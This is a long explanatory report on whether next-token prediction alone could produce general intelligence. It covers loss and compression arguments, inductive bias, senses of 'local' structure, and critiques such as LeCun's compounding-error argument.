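# Whether next-token prediction alone can yield general intelligence, and whether neural networks' bias toward local structure prevents it

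## What next-token prediction is, and what "alone" and "local" mean here

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each way it might continue. Today's chatbots and coding agents begin as language models, which developers first train on a single task, next-token prediction, meaning guessing the next small piece of text (a token) from the text so far. Researchers disagree about whether that task, carried far enough, would produce general intelligence. Some hold that no system could predict text very well without understanding what it describes. Others think the task is the wrong one, or that neural networks (the kind of program that does the predicting) learn local patterns and miss larger structure. Much of the disagreement involves words that people use in several senses, so this section explains the mechanics first and then distinguishes those senses.

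### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

The small pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of open models. The larger models use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and the smallest uses one of 64,256. The smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens.

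At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest thinly. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a probability of one in a hundred costs about 6.6 bits, and full confidence in the right token costs nothing. The loss is the average penalty over all T positions:

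loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A network that spread its probability evenly over 250,624 tokens would have a loss of just under 18 bits per token. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this loss. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses the same objective as a sum of log probabilities to maximise.

The loss has a floor above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no predictor can average less than 1 bit per toss on a record of fair coin tosses. A model can improve only by narrowing the gap between its loss and this floor. The remaining uncertainty is called conditional entropy, which is how uncertain an ideal predictor would still be about the next token after seeing a given length of context (the earlier tokens). On average, more context can lower conditional entropy but cannot raise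 it.

A next-token predictor implicitly assigns a probability to whole passages, even entire books. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, warn against confusing this process with teacher forcing, the training procedure in which the model always predicts from the true preceding tokens and never from its own output.

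### How a transformer reads earlier text

Most current language models are transformers, and attention is the part that matters for this dispute. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. In "Maria locked the door because she", the position of "she" can give a large weight to "Maria" and very little to "the". A mask hides later tokens so that the network can't copy the token it is supposed to predict. The largest K2-Horizon model repeats this operation in 61 layers, each working on the output of the layer below.

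*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, compares it with convolutional networks in which the number of steps needed to relate two positions grows with the distance between them. In a transformer that number is constant, so this operation can connect a token to one fifty thousand places back as directly as to its neighbour.

That describes what the network can reach, but a long context does not guarantee that the model makes good use of distant evidence. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, note that a larger pool of candidates can interfere with finding the right one. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the length of the text, which has led to changes in design. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, describe a shift among the main open models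 towards hybrids, in which only some of the layers have full attention. Other layers may compress the past into a running summary or look through a sliding window. *DASH* (2026), a paper on designing such hybrids, defines a window of w tokens as one in which the token at position t reads only positions t − w + 1 to t. Liu and colleagues used a window of 128 tokens in their experiments and, by default, three windowed layers for each full-attention layer. So a preference for nearby tokens is now sometimes part of the design, though the full-attention layers keep the whole context within reach.

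### The stages of training, and what "alone" means

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's parameters. The K2 Team first pretrained its largest model with next-token prediction on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and multilingual text, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. This stage used most of the computing power, and *K2-Horizon* credits it with most of the model's knowledge and general command of language. The team then trained the model with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data and lengthened the context in steps to about 512,000 tokens.

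Reinforcement learning came next. The team trained a separate copy of the model in each of five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox, a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of good behaviour. Many developers do that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

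Next-token prediction differs from other training in what the model learns from. As *Controllable AI* (2026) explains, fine-tuning on demonstrations continues the pretraining loss on a smaller, curated set, so the model is still predicting text that came from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected score of the model's own outputs, which may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid.

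"Alone" here means pretraining with no further training, which produces a base model. People may still prompt a base model cleverly or have it write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer, because neither changes how it learned. Synthetic training data makes the distinction slightly less strict. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, which generally means that other models wrote or reworked them, and the later prediction stage included records of AI agents at work. If models trained with reinforcement learning produced some of that text, a network trained only to predict tokens could still pick up part of what those models had learned from reinforcement learning.

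### Three claims that people run together

"Prediction leads to general intelligence" can mean at least three things, and someone can accept one of them while doubting the others.

The ideal-predictor claim is that a hypothetical machine that predicts text perfectly would be generally intelligent. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, analyse the best-known candidate for such a machine, Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. On any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of any other predictor in the mixture by at most an amount set by that predictor's weight. No algorithm can compute Solomonoff induction, so even if the ideal-predictor claim is true, it leaves open what a network on real hardware can do.

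The learnability claim is that real networks, trained by prediction, can come close to that ideal. The chain rule guarantees that some next-token predictor matches any given distribution of text, including the proofs of great mathematicians, but Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this does not imply training will find it. Coming close is also hard to judge from the loss, which is an average. Most tokens in a proof are routine, so a model could have close to the minimum average loss while doing badly on the one line that contains the key idea. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, raises the related worry that a model may predict plausible sequences and still be unreliable about what would happen under an unfamiliar intervention.

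The sufficiency claim is that prediction with no other training is enough in practice, given the data and computing power that people can actually get. The strongest current systems have also had reinforcement learning, so their successes show what the two kinds of training can do together. Developers' use of reinforcement learning doesn't show that it was necessary, since it might just be more efficient.

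### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

The objection that neural networks favour local structure concerns their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer one pattern over others that fit the same data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues use a counting argument to show that nothing can learn without an inductive bias, so having one is not in itself a defect.

Suppose an unknown rule f turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. You see that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people guess that f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits all three observations and gives f(0) = 9. Sixteen inputs remain unseen, each with 19 possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ rules fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of f(0),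 so a learner with no preference among the rules has learned nothing about f(0).

A learner can't avoid this problem by drawing on experience with earlier problems, because predicting the next sort of rule from previous ones is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. The general lesson in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) is that any procedure that maps data alone to conclusions must have an inductive bias.

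*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) recounts the mathematician David Wolpert's version of these results, in which every learner averages exactly 50% on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. These results are easy to over-read, because nearly all of those problems are patternless noise and the real world is not. A learner's success depends on how well its bias suits the problems it will meet. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that large networks lean towards patterns that short programs can generate. Such a bias would be useful almost anywhere, but they leave open how far it extends, and the critics suspect that the networks' bias is narrower.

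### Four senses of "local"

"Local" is where I-know-what-you-mean agreement does the most damage, because at least four different properties go by that name.

- Tokens near each other in the text. The last two words are enough to continue "in spite" with "of", whereas naming the murderer at the end of a detective novel may take a clue from two hundred pages earlier.
- Answers that depend on few inputs. In a puzzle that Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, gave to transformers, a list of links forms either one large ring or two rings half the size, and anyone who reads fewer than half of the links has no clue which.
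- Answers blended from nearby training examples, also called interpolation. A program that values a house by averaging the prices of the five most similar houses in its records works this way.
- An objective that looks one step ahead. Under teacher forcing, a model learning routes through a maze gets a mark for each turn with all the correct earlier turns in view, and never for whether a route of its own would have reached the exit.

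The distance between inputs and the number of inputs a problem needs can vary independently. Copying a password from fifty thousand tokens back spans a long distance but depends on very few inputs. The ring puzzle can fit into a few lines of text, with every token close to every other, and still require many of them at once. Full attention removes the obstacle of distance but does not by itself reduce the number of inputs a problem needs.

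Interpolation is local in another sense, because "nearby" refers to similar examples in the training data rather than positions in a text. The nearest-neighbour method, an example in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), does well where similar cases have similar answers and fails badly where they don't. Whether the method is shallow depends on how similarity is measured, since two chess positions can differ by one pawn and have opposite outcomes.

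The one-step objective is the sense of "local" most likely to mislead. A loss that scores only the next token doesn't confine the model to short-range thinking, because the best guess about that token may depend on where the whole passage is heading. Bachmann and Nagarajan worry more specifically that the correct earlier tokens supplied during training can reveal so much of the answer that the model doesn't learn to plan it.

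### What counts as general intelligence

In this report, general intelligence means the ability to do most cognitive tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a skilled person. The definition excludes physical tasks and does not require the system to be conscious or to think as people do.

Other definitions would change the answer, sometimes before any evidence is considered. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived with the first large language models. They were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On that view, next-token prediction has already produced AGI, and only its quality is still in dispute. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system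 shouldn't need to consume the whole internet. By that standard, learning from trillions of tokens counts against a system however capable it becomes.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Those scores are now out of date, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories, which bears directly on "alone". A base model's parameters stay fixed once pretraining ends, so without some added form of memory it would probably lose those ten points no matter how well it predicted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also does not state whether performing when prompted is enough, which matters a good deal for a system that only continues the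 text it is given.

Claims about the newest systems are similarly loose. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Jensen Huang of NVIDIA nor Greg Brockman of OpenAI named a definition or a test when they suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. "Including unfamiliar ones" is the hardest part of the working definition to satisfy. It is also the hardest to test, because a base model is trained on so much text that few tasks are certain to be new to it.

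## The case that predicting text well requires modelling what produced it

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with spaces counted as letters. The person learned the correct letter after each miss. In one passage of 129 letters, the person guessed 89 correctly (69%). Most of the misses came at the start of a word or syllable, where the sentence could still continue in many ways.

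Shannon then copied out the passage, replacing every letter the person had guessed correctly with a dash. The copy contains as much information as the original, though it appears to contain much less, because a second person who always made the same guesses from the same text could use it to recover the whole passage. They would guess each letter in turn, keeping the guess where the copy has a dash and using the copy's letter where it has one. Anyone who can predict a text can therefore store it in less space, as long as the reader has the same predictor.

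In a further experiment, the person guessed each letter until they got it right. When they could see about 100 earlier letters, their first guess was correct 80 times in 100. Shannon used the number of guesses each letter took to estimate that, apart from sampling error, English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for an ideal predictor with that much context. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits, and accounting for how common each one is lowers that only to 4.03. The rest of the reduction came from what the person knew about words, idioms and grammar, which Shannon described as knowledge of the statistics of the language. People who think that prediction leads to intelligence argue that such knowledge eventually stops improving predictions, and that further improvement requires knowledge of what the text is about.

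### From predictor to compressor

A program can do the twin's job by arithmetic coding, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used in *Language Modeling Is Compression* to turn language models into compressors. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the share of the token that occurred, divides that share in the same way for the next token, and repeats this until the text ends. Then it sends a short binary number that identifies a range inside the final interval.

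Suppose the model gives the three tokens that occur probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9. If the first token has the lower half of the interval, the encoder keeps 0 to 0.5. If the second has the top quarter of that, it keeps 0.375 to 0.5, and if the third has the bottom nine tenths of what remains, it keeps 0.375 to 0.4875. The final width is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.1125. Its negative base-2 logarithm is about 3.15 bits, with 1 from the first token, 2 from the second and about 0.15 from the third. The encoder sends the four bits 0110, because every binary fraction that begins 0.0110 falls between 0.375 and 0.4375, which is inside the interval.

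Rounding happens once per message, so it hardly matters for a long text. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) puts the expected overhead at no more than 2 bits per sequence. To decode, the receiver runs the same model, finds the token whose share contains the number, adds that token to the context and repeats.

For each token, the training loss penalises the model by the number of bits needed to encode that token using the model's predictions. The loss in bits per token is therefore the size of the compressed text per token, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), large language models are now by far the most effective text compressors. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that they compress text like Wikipedia to roughly 10%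 of its original size, against about 33% for gzip, a standard compression program.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. Delétang and colleagues had gzip compress a passage with each possible next byte added, and gave the highest probability to the byte that lengthened the file least. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) points out that this method risks adding a small error at every token, and gives a construction that incurs the error only once, for a restricted class of compressors. Nobody thinks that gzip understands what it compresses, so the equivalence of prediction and compression can't by itself show that prediction requires modelling what produced the text, and the argument has to be about predicting extremely well.

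### Why only the true probabilities minimise the loss

Write p for the true probability of each possible next token and q for the model's probability. The expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

Here −Σ p log p is the entropy, the lowest expected loss any predictor can achieve. The remaining term, Σ p log (p/q), is the model's divergence from the true distribution. It is zero if q equals p for every token and positive otherwise.

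A bent coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits per toss. A model that gives heads 50% has an expected loss of 1 bit, and one that gives heads 90% has an expected loss of about 0.94. Only a model that gives heads exactly 75% reaches the minimum of 0.81. The same holds for a language model in every context that can arise, so it can lower its expected loss wherever its probabilities are wrong. This minimum applies to new text. A model can get below it on its training text by memorising, but *Know Your Limits* proves that doing so makes the model generalise worse.

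*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the point from single tokens to passages. Its proof covers recurrent networks, which process text in order and carry forward a running memory. Suppose a checker, a small program that examines k tokens at a time, is meant to distinguish the model's text from real text, perhaps by testing whether the steps in a piece of algebra are valid. If the checker has any success, making the continuations it flags less likely must lower the model's next-token loss. A slightly larger network could have the checker built in, so if no slightly larger network can reach a noticeably lower loss, no such checker exists. The size of network that the proof needs grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

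This is a good answer to the complaint that an objective which scores one token at a time can teach only one-step structure. However, the proof assumes that training finds the lowest loss available to a network of a given size, which real training doesn't guarantee. It also allows the network a running time that grows faster than exponentially with k. The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. For a checker that reads 100 tokens at a time and flags the model's text 10 percentage points more often than real text, the guaranteed reduction in loss is only about 0.00004 bits per token.

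### Why short explanations predict well

The loss depends on a model's probabilities and not on how the model arrives at them. Two older ideas connect good prediction with finding the rule behind the data. Minimum description length is the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the model and the data encoded with its help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the usual form, in which L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe a model H:

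L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log P(x | H) ]

A text containing every sum of two three-digit numbers would have 810,000 sums. Each answer takes about 11 bits to specify, so a table of answers needs nearly 9 million bits, while a program that adds and carries needs a few thousand at most. The table would be shorter than the program if the text had only twenty sums, but with enough data, learning the rule lets a model predict the answers using fewer bits.

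Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable ideal predictor described earlier, takes this preference to its limit. It assigns a text x the probability S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x), where the sum covers every program q that makes predictions and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, which is where the limit on its extra loss comes from:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

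If a program of 10,000 bits generated the text, Solomonoff induction's total loss is at most about 10,000 bits more than that program's, which averages 0.01 bits per token over a million tokens. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) sets out the rest of the proof. The total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, so a limit on the total means that the predictions must be close to correct at most positions once the text is much longer than the program. An ideal learner that prefers short programs therefore comes to predict as the true source would. A neural network is not an ideal learner of this kind, though it may share some of the preference for short programs.

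### A text model that compresses pictures

Delétang and colleagues tested how well a language model can compress data other than text. They took Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, and used it without further training to compress a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format, and 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. The paper's results table instead gives 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which are still smaller than the PNG and FLAC results.

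Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia compressed other Wikipedia text well but made the images about twice as large. Broad training had evidently given Chinchilla the ability to pick up the pattern of an unfamiliar sequence while processing it, which is a rather surprising kind of generality. The result is weaker evidence that the model represented what produced the data, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a predictor can exploit that without representing what a picture shows.

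These percentages leave out the model itself, which the receiver needs to decode the data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it raises the figures for a gigabyte of data to 14,048% for images and 14,021% for speech, so Chinchilla is a very poor explanation of one gigabyte of any data by the standard of minimum description length. The model's size is fixed, so it matters less as the data grows. On Wikipedia text, which Chinchilla compressed to 8.3% of its original size and gzip to 32.3%, Chinchilla's total including the model would fall below gzip's after about 580 gigabytes.

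The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the parameters by starting with the same untrained network and training it in step, using each piece of data once they have both seen it. The message then consists of the training program and the data, encoded by a model that steadily improves. Delétang and colleagues note that this method compresses better for very large networks, though it requires a great deal of computation. A network's score then depends on how quickly its loss falls during training, with no penalty for size as such.

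### The argument as its supporters put it

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after GPT-4 launched. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes text as a projection of the world and says that a network that compresses the statistics of text really well learns some representation of the process that produced it. His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the culprit, and the next word the model has to predict is the culprit's name. A model familiar with detective novels could spread the probability over the suspects, but to do much better it would have to put the clues together.

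Sutskever also thinks that a model can learn from text about things it has never perceived. Text-only networks can learn that red is more like orange than like blue, because people's writing gradually reveals information about colour and there is a great deal of it. In his view, the model's knowledge comes from prediction, and the later stages of training specify how it should behave. He does not go as far as saying that prediction alone will be enough in practice, and he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the present approach would go very far but was probably not quite the form that AGI would take.

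Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, makes the case by tracing what a model learns as its loss falls. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces brings this down to about 5 bits, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. What it still has to learn comes up less often and is harder to learn. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random for someone named Janelle makes mistakes that readers easily notice, yet always getting the pronoun right would lower its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that somebody is dead would lower it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

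Gwern estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and models at the time were more than 0.4 bits worse. The gap came from everything the models still got wrong, from what happens to ice cream in a freezer to who is plotting against whom at a dinner party. Models learn the easy patterns first, so the last reductions in loss must require the most reasoning. Memorising is not enough, as the minimum description length principle suggests. Sums are easier to memorise at first, but no network can store all the arithmetic on the internet, and eventually the simplest way to predict it is to learn how to do arithmetic.

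Gwern admits that the thesis had long seemed to him like a magic trick. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but nothing showed that training would reach that loss. Training might need more text than exists, or the network might just keep absorbing surface detail. GPT-3 persuaded him that training would work. That conclusion is a judgement about how real networks behave, which doesn't follow from the mathematics of compression.

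Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) responds to the claim that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting when wrong. Someone facing a tiger predicts best by knowing that tigers pounce. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But a person doing a sum isn't thinking about prediction, just as they aren't thinking about reproduction, which evolution selected for. Alexander argues that the training task similarly shapes a network but doesn't determine how it works inside. In one Anthropic study, Claude worked out where to break a line of text by tracking its position along curves in a six-dimensional space, a process very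 unlike consulting a list of likely next words.

The comparison with brains shows that being trained to predict doesn't make a system "just" a predictor. It is weaker support for the claim that next-token prediction alone can yield general intelligence, since brains also learn from reward and from acting on the world, and Alexander describes the analogy as close but not exact.

### A short program that no efficient predictor can recover

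A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one with more than negligible success. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input. Finzi and colleagues explain that the generator's output meets this condition exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss.

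Suppose such a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The program is short, and the seed is the only other thing needed to reproduce the string. Solomonoff induction would infer both from an early stretch and predict nearly all the rest. A predictor that has to finish in a reasonable time would have a loss of about 1 bit per bit throughout. That is the lowest loss it could achieve, yet it would have learned nothing about the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for an efficient observer, the output of such a generator has nearly the maximum possible entropy and almost no structure to learn.

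Modern cryptography depends on pseudorandom generators, though nobody has proved that they exist. Goldberg and colleagues show that if secure cryptography is possible, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict everything that short, fast programs generate. They add that this is consistent with the success of machine learning, because practical systems aren't guaranteed to learn every such program and no one has found them breaking standard codes.

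People rarely write pseudorandom strings, apart from passwords and encryption keys, but ordinary text contains milder cases. Cao and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author can easily write such a sentence by choosing two primes and multiplying them beforehand. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which computer scientists think is infeasible for large enough numbers. Much human writing similarly reports the result of work that the author did off the page. So a predictor with the lowest achievable loss need not have recovered the process that produced the text. It is still defensible to make the narrower claim about text that people write for other people to follow, which is most text.

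### Different mechanisms, same predictions

Training can't distinguish between two mechanisms that assign the same probabilities. An almanac of planetary positions could be calculated from ellipses around the Sun or from circles upon circles around the Earth, and with enough circles the printed tables would agree. A model that predicted the almanac perfectly might contain either mechanism. They would differ only in cases the almanac doesn't cover, such as the path of a new spacecraft, which is the sort of unfamiliar intervention that worried Zhu. Minimum description length favours the ellipses because they are simpler, but ordinary training doesn't directly minimise description length. The guarantee for Solomonoff induction also applies only to its predictions, not to which programs in the mixture produce them.

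A predictor with limited computing power may even do better by using a different mechanism from the true one. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off and recognisable moving shapes emerge. A predictor without enough computing power to simulate every step can instead learn the shapes and how they behave. Its model then describes something real and is more elaborate than the rules, though it doesn't include them. Similarly, no language model will contain a simulation of an author's neurons. Supporters of the argument should expect at most a model at the level of beliefs, motives and events, which would be enough for most purposes.

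### How little a rare inference changes the average

A predictor can achieve a low average loss while ignoring everything that happened long ago. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) shows that if a sequence's entire past carries I bits of information about its future, the best predictor that uses only the last ℓ symbols has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ. If I is 1,000 bits and the window is 10,000 symbols, the excess is at most 0.1 bits per symbol, whatever mechanism produced the sequence. Such a predictor might need an impossibly large table of contexts, so the result doesn't show how to build one.

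The same problem arises with reasoning. Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires reasoning, and that a model which learns to do it raises the correct token's probability from 5% to 80%. This saves 4 bits on that token, but lowers the average loss by only 0.004 bits per token. The model could gain as much by saving a hundredth of a bit on each of the 400 most routine tokens in every 1,000. Sutskever's example of predicting the murderer's name in a novel is more extreme. If there are six equally likely suspects, raising the culprit's probability from one sixth to two thirds saves 2 bits, or 0.00002 bits per token in a novel of 100,000 tokens.

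Gwern would accept these figures, and his pronoun example illustrates the same point. He concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, while a sceptic can conclude that training puts little pressure on a model to gain them. An experiment by Rinberg and colleagues gives limited support to Gwern's view that a few bits can matter a lot. A small Claude model generated ten yes-or-no questions about problems it had got wrong, and a larger model answered them. With those ten bits, the small model closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But when the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the benchmarks and better on two, so much of the gain came from the extra working rather than the ten bits.

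Gwern also asked how anyone could deny that a model truly understands if it predicts text at under 0.7 bits per character. Chinchilla's 8.3% compression rate on Wikipedia is about 0.66 bits per character, yet Chinchilla was weaker than GPT-4, which itself fell far short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Chinchilla's score benefited from repetitive formatting code in the Wikipedia file and from having seen Wikipedia in training, but a threshold that a model can pass with such help is still a weak test of understanding.

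The average saving per token is small, but the total is large. If reasoning saves 4 bits on one token in 1,000, it saves 60 billion bits, or 7.5 gigabytes, over 15 trillion tokens, which is about the size of K2-Horizon's main pretraining stage. By the standard of minimum description length, any reasoning mechanism that takes less than 7.5 gigabytes to describe is then worth including. Next-token prediction therefore does reward reasoning, if the text contains that much of it. But a network has limited capacity, and training improves it through small adjustments, so training may favour thousands of simpler improvements that help immediately over a mechanism that helps only when it is nearly complete.

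## The case that the training objective is the wrong one

Some critics think next-token prediction is the wrong training task for a network of any size. They argue that errors accumulate as a model writes, that being shown the right answer during training lets it get by without planning, that scoring one token at a time makes it short-sighted, and that learning requires goals and consequences. Each argument has received a serious reply.

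### Errors that pile up

The best-known complaint comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist of Meta's research group and now chairs the company AMI Labs. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, pictured all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of stepping outside the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens stays inside it with probability

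P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of error (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 tries. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the 1,000-token figure only to about 37%. LeCun's slide presentation described this problem as unfixable without a major redesign.

The version of the slide in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* adds that the formula assumes independent errors. Exponential decline doesn't require independence, though. Let eₜ be the probability that token t leaves the tree, given that no earlier token did. Then the probability of a correct answer is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), however the errors depend on each other. This product must shrink exponentially only if eₜ stays above some fixed positive level. If later tokens are less likely to go wrong because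 earlier ones determine what must follow, the product can shrink much more slowly or level off.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that later tokens do become less likely to be wrong. It cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended much on distant context, and suggests that nearly all the serious risk lies in such "key" tokens. Suppose each key token has a 1% chance of error and the others have none. A text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens would then be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% chance of error. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, a text of 100,000 tokens has 9,000 of them and almost no chance of being correct. Exponential decay is avoided only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The paper offers that as a hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile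 with the paper's claim that the proportion of key tokens is stable. The paper describes its account as a synthesis and doesn't fit it to any benchmark.

The assumption that errors are permanent is easier to attack. In LeCun's tree, an answer can't recover from an error, but a model working through a calculation can write a wrong figure and then correct it. Gwern made this point in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, arguing that the probability of error rises and then falls during written-out reasoning, so it can't only accumulate. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes testing a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery at every step. If the chance of going wrong is 1% per step and the chance of recovering is 10%, the system eventually spends 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or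 91%, of its time on track, however much longer the answer gets.

Recovering from an error helps when the final answer is what counts. It doesn't help if the message has already been sent or the model can't recognise the error. Miranda is mainly interested in systems with a verifier, such as a proof checker that rejects an invalid step so the model can try another. For this reason, Bachmann and Nagarajan treat compounding errors as a failure to carry out a plan, which leaves open whether the model had learned a good plan.

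Errors do accumulate in some tasks. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied long, repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as arithmetic, using Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1. They argue that small inaccuracies in attention add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Using two numbers, roughly a noise rate and a count of plausible wrong tokens, they predicted accuracy well on a variety of tasks, though not all. They also found ways to lower the error rate by changing the prompt. So LeCun's formula identifies a real problem with long outputs, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a next-token predictor can do.

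### Predicting states instead of tokens

LeCun now argues more from what language models leave out. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that current systems are helpless in the physical world, and that almost none of the agents now being built can predict the results of their own actions. He regards large language models as essentially a dead end on the path to human-like intelligence. In Seoul in October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that next-word prediction works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. This is a considerable concession, because his 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things such models were not good for.

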